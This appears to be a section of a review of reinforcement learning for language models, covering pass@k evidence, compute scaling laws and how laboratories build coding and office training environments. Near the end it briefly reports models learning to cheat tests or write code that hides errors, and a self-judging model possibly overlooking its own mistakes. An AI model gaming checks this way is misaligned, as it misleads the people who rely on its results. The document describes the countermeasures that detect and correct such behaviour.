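With enough attempts, a model can get a right answer by luck, and a model that varies its guesses is more likely to do so than one that repeats itself. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, random guessing has a 68% chance of hitting the right option at least once in four attempts and a 99% chance in 16. Qwen's base model scored 69% with four attempts and 91% with 16, so its perfect score with 1,024 attempts doesn't measure its knowledge of science.

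AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would hit the right answer at least once on 64% of the problems, and with 128 guesses it would do so on 12%. Models do not guess so evenly, but a correct answer among 1,024 attempts is weak evidence that the model solved the problem.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems to check whether it was sound. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had correct reasoning. The trained model's count was 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. The base models therefore solved most of these problems through correct reasoning at least once, though the AIME sample is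 tiny. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that grading the reasoning as well as the answer can change which model scores higher.

Programming and planning tests are much less open to this problem, because a random guess will almost never produce a program that passes every test or a plan that delivers three boxes in the right order. The lost sorting program and the gains on BoxNet therefore deserve more weight than the changes on AIME or GPQA.

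### Choosing strategies

Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the model's strategies. They took 16 attempts by Qwen at each of 240 questions before RL and 16 after it, and had a language model sort the attempts by strategy, such as simplifying an equation or searching through all possible cases. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, in line with the loss of variety described earlier. But 487 of the 3,840 attempts after RL (12.7%) used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

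Many of those strategies were probably not new. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 attempts. On one programming question, all 16 of the base model's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the search range. Binary search is standard, so the large amount of code used to train the base model surely included it. RL made the model more likely to use it on this question.

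Cheng and colleagues' theory treats an attempt as a choice of strategy $z$ followed by an answer $y$ that carries it out:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x)=\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Under simplifying assumptions, training ends with the model using only the set $S$ of strategies that the training problems support most strongly, in the same proportions as before. If $M$ is the set of strategies that work on a new problem and $\pi_0$ is the base model, the chance of choosing one that works becomes

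$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(M)=\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

Suppose the base model uses strategy A on a new problem 0.02% of the time, B 0.06% of the time and C otherwise, and training eliminates C while keeping the ratio of A to B the same. If only A works, the chance that the model chooses it rises from 0.02% to 25%. Assuming that the right strategy always leads to the right answer, pass@1024 rises from about 19% to nearly 100%, although the model has learned no new strategy. If only C works, the trained model can't solve a problem that the base model almost always solved.

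The theory accounts for both the gains and the losses. It can't show that RL never creates a new strategy, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

#### Effects outside mathematics

A preference for certain strategies can carry over to other subjects, where it may help or hurt accuracy. The table shows some of the accuracy scores Cheng and colleagues reported after training on mathematics alone. For comparison, they also trained Qwen to imitate 40,000 solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

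| Test | Qwen: before | Qwen: RL | Qwen: imitation | Gemma: before | Gemma: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench, planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse, calling software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
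| HaluEval, spotting false answers | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

RL on the same problems improved Qwen's planning but hurt its tool use, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Imitation raised AIME scores much more than RL did, which fits Yue and colleagues' point about stronger teachers, but it hurt performance in other areas far more. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics after imitating the same solutions.

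Some of this forgetting affects habits more than knowledge. In one ToolUse problem, Qwen had to request five facts about axolotls. It made the correct request both before and after RL, but after RL it went on to invent further exchanges and repeat the request, so it failed. HaluEval questions require a yes or no, so random answers would score about 50%. A score of zero probably means that the model no longer answered in the required form.

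### What changes inside the model

A model's score can also rise because it has learned the required form. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They trained one autoencoder on 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from a GRPO run in mathematics, so that each feature had the same meaning across checkpoints.

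Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in the model's last layers. Those that grew stronger were active on arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. Features related to a problem's content, such as its objects and units, grew weaker. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 updates.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features directly to the starting model's activity, without any RL. Under strict grading, which requires a correct answer in the trained format, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's 17.5%. In their abstract, they report that this method recovers about 80% of RL's gain. Accuracy changed much less under lenient grading, which ignores the format. Most of the short RL run's gain therefore came from putting answers the model could already produce into a format the grader could read.

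Another 2,000 updates raised accuracy under lenient grading from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that better formatting can't explain. Du and colleagues also found features whose removal badly damaged the model's arithmetic, but adding them to the starting model recovered only a small part of the gain from RL.

One test of whether RL adds new abilities used 29 school word problems that a related model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model before RL solved all 29. This is only weak evidence that RL adds no new abilities, because the problems were easy enough that the model already solved them 23.5% of the time with one sampled attempt.

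### Agents that search

An agent can't solve some problems in one step, however many times it tries. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first find out who directed the film and then search for that person. Zhai and colleagues expected RL to help most with such problems, because the agent has to combine steps that it may rarely combine on its own.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, half of which needed two dependent searches like these and half two independent ones. Another copy of the model imitated expert solutions to the same questions. Each agent then had 64 attempts at each test problem, with up to five searches per attempt except in mathematics, where there was no search tool:

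| Problems (100 of each) | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, not trained | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded the range of problems the agent could solve when searches depended on one another. On these tasks, the trained agent solved five problems that the original had not and failed one that the original had solved. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. In mathematics, which the training did not include, the trained agent gained three problems and lost three.

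The comparison with imitation gives stronger evidence. On dependent searches, the RL agent solved nine problems that the imitating agent missed, and missed only one that the imitating agent solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the agent's searches less varied, with about 15 different sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 before training and 46 after RL.

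With a single attempt, however, the RL agent was slightly less accurate than the original on dependent searches, at 33.5% against 36.3%. RL rewards single attempts, so it should have raised this figure first, and the drop suggests that the training had little benefit on new questions. The agent did solve more problems within 64 attempts, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to reweighting, meaning that it more often used strategies it already had. They call this gain capability expansion, but that is a looser standard than their own definition.

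### A few examples from a teacher

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger teacher model to get around this. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find those the model rarely or never solved. They picked 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, had the teacher write worked solutions, and trained the model to imitate them. They then ran ordinary RL on problems chosen to be hard, but not so hard that every attempt would fail.

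Cai and colleagues' method raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Plain RL lowered it by 0.5 points. These averages cover five models of seven or eight billion parameters and three mathematics tests. The contrast was greatest with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, where pass@256 fell from 73.6% to 55.4% with plain RL and rose to 88.0% with Cai and colleagues' method. In 538 cases, a starting model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After training with the method, the models solved 226 of these, but they no longer solved 38 others that they had solved before.

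If these results hold up, a handful of solutions from outside can help a model solve problems that it would not learn to solve through RL alone. But the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt, and Qwen3-8B scored 20.3%. The somewhat larger Qwen3-14B-Base scored 75.5% in Cheng and colleagues' work. Many answers may have been marked wrong because of their format or length. If so, some of the gains could be the kind that Du and colleagues found. The paper's numbers also disagree in places. For one model, it reports 86 unsolved problems, but its pass@256 scores imply 53.

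Cai and colleagues compared their method only with plain RL and the starting models, so the teacher's contribution is unclear. Part of the gain could have come from choosing better problems.

### Whether a rare success is an ability

People who think the training adds no new abilities can always reply that the base model would have solved a problem with more attempts, but this reply becomes meaningless when the number of attempts is large enough. Before training, AlphaZero's network could in principle have played a perfect game of chess by accident, but nobody would say that it knew how to play. Yue and colleagues accept that success after an astronomically large number of attempts would prove nothing, and they base their argument on 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is practical for a developer.

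An ability that appears once in a million attempts is useless to almost everyone, because finding the one success would take a reliable checker and an enormous amount of computing power. RL could not use it either, since a group of 16 attempts would have a 0.0016% chance of containing a success.

The distinction between new abilities and more reliable ones also weakens as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 98%, the model completes the task 67% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice only the trained model can do the whole task. On this account, it is reasonable to describe RL's effect on a model as reweighting, but that description is a poor guide to how much the model can gain.

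### Small models and frontier runs

All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the runs were short. Cheng and colleagues' main results come from 200 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Du and colleagues found that formatting improved first and reasoning later, so short runs probably make RL look more superficial than it is. Most of the training problems were in mathematics, which large base models have already seen a lot of. By contrast, the base models rarely succeeded on BoxNet, and it showed some of the largest gains in coverage.

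A larger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, which gives RL more to reinforce. But a larger base model also makes it harder to show that RL adds new abilities, because more of what the trained model does will already appear in the base model's rare attempts. Frontier models' results in mathematics, covered in a later section, don't settle the dispute. A test would need many samples from the same model before RL, and companies seldom release that version of their strongest models.

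### What a continuing loop needs

The within-run loop depends mainly on whether the policy sometimes succeeds within the 8 or 16 attempts that training typically allows. Reweighting can keep the loop going for a while, because a model that performs one step reliably can sometimes complete longer solutions that include it. But reweighting can also make the model stop producing some kinds of solution. The model that stopped producing fast programs for the sorting problem no longer generates any correct attempts at it, so further RL on that problem would have nothing to reinforce.

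To keep adding new abilities, the training loop therefore needs problems near the model's limit and attempts varied enough that some succeed. When every attempt fails, it needs information from elsewhere. Cai and colleagues got this information from a stronger model, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use. Wu and colleagues used hints based on reference solutions, which don't require a stronger model but do require someone to know the solution already.

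In the successor loop, a developer trains a new base model on its predecessor's successful attempts, which can make once-rare solutions common before RL begins. Even if RL adds no new abilities, it would then contribute to later progress by making rare successes frequent enough to collect.

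## How much more computing power buys

More computing power can prolong the within-run loop by allowing more updates and more attempts at problems the model rarely solves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) on R1-Zero's RL, equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1. How long developers can keep improving models this way depends on how much each further increase in compute improves them.

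### Where the compute goes

An RL run uses compute to generate attempts, grade them and update the model. Updating usually takes the most arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to generate a token and $6N$ to train on it. But generating can take longer, because the model writes one token at a time and the processor has to read the parameters from memory for each one. During an update, the text already exists, so the processor can work on all its tokens together.

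When hardware generates many attempts at once, each read of the model's parameters serves all of them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, found that a batch four times as large let the same hardware generate text 2.29 times as fast. A larger batch saves time only if generation speeds up by more than the number of attempts needed to reach a given accuracy grows. When they doubled the batch but kept the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the model needed 67% more attempts and the run took longer. When they raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, larger batches cut the time by up to 29%. This advantage had disappeared by 2,048 problems per update, with eight attempts at each.

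Comparing an answer with a key takes almost no compute, but a judge model uses a noticeable part of the budget. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with a fixed compute budget. With rule-based rewards, the runs with the highest training reward often used about 72% of their compute for updates. With a seven-billion-parameter judge scoring the reasoning, that share fell to about 44%. The best division also changed with model size and with the test used to compare runs, so neither figure applies generally. Wilhelm and Kao made only two attempts per problem and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which is far from how companies train their largest models.

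### Little feedback from long tasks

A score of pass or fail provides at most one bit of information per attempt, and much less if the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. A longer attempt costs more to generate but still ends in one score. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimates the consequences in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025):

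| Training | Tokens generated per score | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, for most of the run | 1 | About 3 bits |
| RL on competition mathematics | More than 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 bits |
| RL on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours | About 1 million | Less than 0.000001 bits |

The million tokens in the last row are a guess. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting what it read and wrote.

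These figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. As Ord acknowledges, knowing whether an attempt succeeded is also nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty web comment. Developers can also get more feedback from each attempt. Explorer-Zero gave partial credit for subtasks, and self-distillation provides feedback on every token.

Ord suspects that the shortage of information will make RL's gains narrow, with large improvements on the tasks a company trains for and few elsewhere. The transfer results in the previous section only partly support this, since mathematics training also improved Qwen's planning.

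### The log-sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it every 100 updates on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of the training set. Apart from the earliest part of each run, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve when they plotted it against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

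Here $C$ is the compute spent on RL and $R(C)$ is the resulting accuracy. $R_0$ is the accuracy before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches but never reaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from $R_0$ to $A$. The exponent $B$ sets how steeply the curve climbs.

Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80%, with $B=1$. It reaches 50% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, about 74.5% with ten times that compute, and about 79.4% with a hundred times. The first tenfold increase after the midpoint adds 24.5 points, while the second adds only 4.9 and takes ten times as much additional compute. With $B=2$, the model would reach 79.4% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

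The ceiling is specific to the model, the training problems and the training method. Once a run is close to it, the developer has to change one of these to make much more progress.

### Raising the ceiling or getting there sooner

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods by their fitted curves. The main results were:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Higher ceiling |
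| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Larger batches | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Higher ceiling with a basic method |
| Generating new attempts while the model updates | Similar ceiling, reached sooner |
| Other ways of rescaling advantages | Little difference |

Developers usually generate attempts with one program and update the model with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO divides one probability by the other, so these small differences distort the updates. More precise arithmetic reduced the differences and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

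A change that raises the ceiling can look harmful in a short experiment. Longer attempts and larger batches both slowed early progress, so a developer who compared methods after a few thousand GPU-hours might have rejected them. The law's main practical use is to help avoid this error, since a researcher can use it to estimate $A$ and $B$ without running every method to its limit.

But the same change can affect the ceiling in one method and mainly the speed in another. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time. Most versions still reached about the same ceiling, including one that went back to DAPO's loss function. That loss had produced a much lower ceiling in the basic method, but in ScaleRL it mainly reduced $B$, from 2.01 to 1.77. Three identical ScaleRL runs gave ceilings that varied by about two points either way, so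 small differences in $A$ mean little.

### Dividing a budget of attempts

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more problems per update, more attempts at each problem, and more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the budget as

$$C=B_p\cdot n\cdot M,$$

where $B_p$ is the number of problems per update, $n$ the number of attempts at each and $M$ the number of updates. A budget of about a million attempts, with 32 problems per update, allows 4,096 updates with eight attempts per problem but only 64 updates with 512.

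In experiments that took about 120,000 GPU-hours, the best number of attempts per problem, $n$, rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Models given few attempts improved quickly but soon stalled, while those given many kept improving for longer. On problems that the base model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 attempts gave the best results at large budgets and 2,048 did no better. Extra attempts made the model more consistent on these problems. On harder problems, which the base model solved at most 6% of the time, extra attempts helped because they found rare successes, and the best $n$ levelled off sooner.

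Khatri and colleagues seem to disagree, since their curves barely changed when they varied $n$. But they tried only 8 to 32 attempts per problem and adjusted the number of problems to keep the total batch size the same. *IsoCompute Playbook* covers a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048. Small differences in $n$ may not matter much, but 8 attempts per problem could still be far too few for a large run.

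### Better base models learn faster

RL also competes with pre-training for compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off with chess, where they had enough compute to repeat the whole process many times. They pre-trained language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and ran RL on puzzles with a single correct solution.

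A model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts moves in games it has not seen, was a good guide to its puzzle accuracy after RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 in size after a small amount of RL and 0.99 after a large amount. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Over the range they tested, Shen and colleagues summarise both effects as

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}),$$

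where $L$ is the pre-training loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. Better pre-training therefore raises both the level and the slope.

Almost all of a small computing budget should go to pre-training, because RL improves a weak model only a little. The best share for RL grows with the budget, and rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. These results are for accuracy with one attempt. When the larger models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL barely increased the fraction of puzzles they solved at least once, and more pre-training often helped more.

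Chess moves are much simpler than language, but Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a mathematics model with a billion parameters, using 14 checkpoints trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. If the pattern holds for larger models, a better base model makes later RL compute more productive, which matters for the successor loop as well as for a single run.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents on two video games, without pre-training, to see how model size and training settings should grow with compute. The best model size grew with compute $C$ roughly as $C^{0.44}$ in one game and $C^{0.43}$ in the other. With a hundred times the compute, the model should be about seven times as large and train on about 13 times as much experience. The best batch size grew about sixfold in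 one game and threefold in the other, while the best learning rate changed little.

The settings these rules predicted worked well for runs with ten times the compute. In the game Starpilot, they scored 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best settings the researchers found. But in the other game, Craftax, the best model size fell over part of the range before rising again. Zheng and colleagues link this to a known problem in which learning one part of a task interferes with learning another, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

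### Predicting longer runs

Khatri and colleagues tested their law by fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicting the next 50,000. The results stayed close to the curve. However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier.

Cheng and colleagues, who trained Qwen on mathematics in the work on reasoning strategies, ran a harder test of prediction that included coding and planning. They fitted curves to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves predicted the later results reliably for mathematics and for the average of all tests, but less reliably for coding and planning.

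They also fitted a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. During the first 200 updates, it was almost indistinguishable from the log-sigmoid law. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler law, while the run trained on mathematics and code flattened as the log-sigmoid law predicts.

The earlier example shows why doubling the compute is a weak test. The straight line below touches the S-shaped curve at its midpoint:

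| Compute | Log-sigmoid law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| 10 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 74.5% | 84.5% |
| 100 × $C_{\text{mid}}$ | 79.4% | 119.1% |

The two laws differ by less than half a point at double the compute, which is smaller than the noise in most tests. At a hundred times the compute, the simple straight-line law predicts an impossible accuracy. Shen and colleagues used the simple law in their chess work because most of their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling.

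Claims that RL shows no sign of slowing deserve the same caution. The AI company Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its Beam model kept improving with more RL compute and showed "no sign of a plateau". The run generated over 100 million attempts, about 19 times as many as R1-Zero's. That is good evidence that large runs can remain useful, but it doesn't rule out a later plateau, because improvement that follows an S-shaped curve also shows no plateau at the halfway point.

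### Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's reply

A reasoning model can also improve by thinking for longer when it answers, which uses more inference compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the gains from inference compute and RL compute, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

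The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times as much RL compute. This is consistent with a later OpenAI chart, in which a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across o1 and o3 raised accuracy on a version of the AIME from about 26% to 88%.

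This was still a good deal for developers, according to Ord, because RL started from such a small base. If pre-training costs 1 unit and RL begins at 0.01, the total rises as follows:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row has ten times as much RL compute as the one before, but the first increase adds only 9% to the total. A chart from xAI suggests that its Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. Ord wrote in November 2025 that another tenfold or hundredfold increase might bring "another jump or two in reasoning ability", after which cheap growth would end. Further progress would then have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

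He also estimates that it would take about a million times as much RL compute to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. This figure is much less certain. It combines the o1 comparison with rough estimates of how much inference compute can substitute for training compute, one of which comes from board games.

In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers. It also accepts that more inference compute often seems the more efficient choice on tasks a model can already solve that way. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI's original charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and the slope depends on the training method. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, for example,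 ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it accounted for so little of the cost.

If each tenfold increase in RL compute produced twice the gain, the 10,000-fold figure would shrink to 100-fold. But ScaleRL's advantage comes from much smaller runs than OpenAI's, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its methods have improved as much.

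Epoch AI's other objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI warns that such figures may overstate the ability of small models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

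Falling costs are good evidence against the claim that expensive reasoning will stay expensive, but weaker evidence against the claim that progress itself is getting more expensive, because anyone who wants the newest ability still pays the launch price. However, RL uses inference to generate attempts, so cheaper inference makes RL cheaper too.

### Whether RL's growth has slowed

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast that growth in RL compute would slow to the trend for overall training compute by 2026. The arithmetic in Ord's argument also suggests a slowdown, because RL compute can grow much faster than the total while it is a small share of it, but not once it is the largest share.

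RL is no longer a small part of training for at least some developers. Beam's RL run used 10,500 processors over four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours if all of them ran throughout. Judging by active parameters and training tokens, Beam's pre-training took about as much computation as that of DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero's base model. DeepSeek's figures imply that pre-training V3 took about 2.7 million GPU-hours, on slower processors than Beam's. Beam's RL therefore probably took more processor time than its pre-training, whereas R1-Zero's RL took less than a twenty-fifth of the time used to pre-train V3.

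A developer in Reflection's position can't increase RL compute tenfold without multiplying its whole training budget, which supports the reasoning behind the forecast. The forecast is plausible, but there are too few public figures to confirm that growth slowed in 2026. Beam is Reflection's first open-weight model, so there is no earlier run to compare it with, and the largest companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for RL.

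## What frontier laboratories train this way and what they gain

Most public detail about RL in current models comes from companies that let others download their models, many of them Chinese. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives one of the fullest accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic rarely disclose the tasks, rewards or computing power behind their models. Outsiders can test those models but can't measure how much of what they do came from RL.

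### Xiaomi's training run

MiMo-V2.6 comes in two sizes. The Pro version has about a trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, while the Flash version has 310 billion and uses 15 billion. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Generating attempts accounted for 43.8% of Pro's RL cost, updating the model for 43.5% and grading for 12.7%.

The algorithm was a form of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per update. Xiaomi's timeline of the two runs covers 30 updates, or about 750,000 attempts for each model. That is a seventh as many as in R1-Zero's run, but these attempts were far longer, averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. Coding made up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13%, general tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4% and context following 3%.

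During RL, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and Flash's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. Few companies publish scores for the same model at the start and end of RL.

An agent also needs a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages what it can see of its earlier work. Xiaomi trained its model with four simple harnesses and tested it with three others, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The average DeepSWE score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%, so the model had learned skills that were not specific to its training harnesses.

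### How developers make environments

Developers now build coding environments in large numbers. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai used more than 10,000 software-engineering environments for an earlier model. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its training needed millions of sandboxes (isolated computing environments) running at once.

DeepSeek starts with a public code repository or a recorded session in which an employee or partner used a coding agent. Models then do most of the work:

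1. An agent checks that the project runs and that software can verify a result. It chooses a starting point, designs several possible changes and lists what the tests should check.
2. Another agent installs the project, writes the tests and the task description, and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several agents attempt the task. An inspection agent reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, ways to cheat, and tests that don't match the description.
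4. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it, makes it easier or harder if necessary, and sends it back to be checked again.

Xiaomi checks its coding tasks in a similar way. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent independently judges whether each solution is correct. The tests may have missed an error if they accept a solution the auditor considers wrong, and may be too strict if they reject one it considers correct. For tasks with a known solution, Xiaomi also runs the tests eight times to find any whose results vary by chance.

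Office work requires more invention. Xiaomi's agents build local imitations of business software and fill them with files and records, some based on real documents. A reviewing agent checks that names, dates and totals agree across the files. Another agent explores the imitation software and its files and writes tasks, each with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria. A program checks criteria such as whether a database contains a certain value, and a language model judges the more open-ended criteria. Xiaomi has models of different abilities attempt the tasks, then revises any rubric under which good work fails or incomplete work passes.

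| Step | What models do | What comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Finding material | Pick out features of existing programs that would make good tasks | Code repositories, employees' requests, reports of failures, licensed data |
| Writing tasks | Write descriptions and extend short tasks into longer ones | Common kinds of professional work |
| Writing tests and rubrics | Write test code and lists of criteria | Software that runs the tests |
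| Filtering | Attempt tasks, look for flaws and repair them | Repeated test runs |

DeepSeek has also trained its model to write better tasks, using RL that rewards difficulty and correctness. A correct task has no serious flaw in its problem, environment or method of checking answers. The model has the same role as the proposer in self-play, except that it can draw on real projects and other agents inspect its work. DeepSeek acknowledges that the model's ability to construct tasks "remains far from perfect".

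Z.ai used a similar process for GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, agents built environments modelled on real software projects and wrote exercises for them, and a judge agent checked that the exercises could be solved. Constellation Research quoted Z.ai as aiming to move from coding exercises toward "real units of expert work".

Agents can find many faults that a person would not have time to look for, but they can also share a misunderstanding with the model whose work they check. In Chauhan and colleagues' experiments, a model that misread "at most 7" wrote answer programs with the same mistake. An auditor that misread the phrase the same way would approve those programs.

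Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks avoid this problem by using a fixed rule. The agent has to find an input that triggers a known bug, and software compares the type and location of the resulting crash with the original bug report. The task description comes from the same report, so the task and the check always refer to the same bug. OSS-Fuzz, a public project that tests open-source programs, provides tens of thousands of suitable bugs, and few other kinds of work have so many confirmed answers.

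### Grading more than pass or fail

Two programs can pass the same tests even if one is clear and the other is full of workarounds. Xiaomi spends extra compute on telling them apart. For some tasks that the model usually solves, an agent writes a rubric in advance after studying several attempts. A grader then scores each new attempt for the quality of its code, $S^{\text{sol}}$, and for how the model worked, $S^{\text{beh}}$. The reward is

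$$R=R^{\text{test}}\cdot S^{\text{sol}}\cdot S^{\text{beh}}.$$

An attempt that passes the tests and has scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns their product, 0.72, while a failed attempt earns 0. If all 16 attempts pass, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but these scores can still separate the better attempts from the worse.

For the other coding tasks, a grader compares all the attempts at a task and ranks the successful ones. It gives each successful attempt $i$ a quality factor $f_i$ of at most 1, which changes its advantage to

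$$A_i'=\lambda f_iA_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sum_j A_j}{\sum_j f_jA_j},$$

where the sums cover only the successful attempts. Suppose that two of four attempts pass, so that each has an advantage of 0.5 before any rescaling, and the grader gives them factors of 1 and 0.5. Then $\lambda=1/0.75=1.33$, and the advantages become 0.67 and 0.33. The total is still 1, but the better program receives twice as much reinforcement. Xiaomi caps $\lambda$ in practice and then subtracts the group's new average.

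Xiaomi tested this method in two coding-only runs of the Flash model. Without the grader, attempts quickly grew longer and more of them reached the length limit, which made accuracy gains hard to sustain. With the grader, accuracy kept improving through update 52. Separate audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly relied on workarounds, such as code that hides errors instead of handling them.

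For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek has the model it is training score its own attempts against written criteria, and RL improves the model's judging along with its answers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The method needs only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek calls the scoring highly robust, but its description of the method includes no comparison with a separate judge. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the model overlooks the same mistakes when it judges as when it writes.

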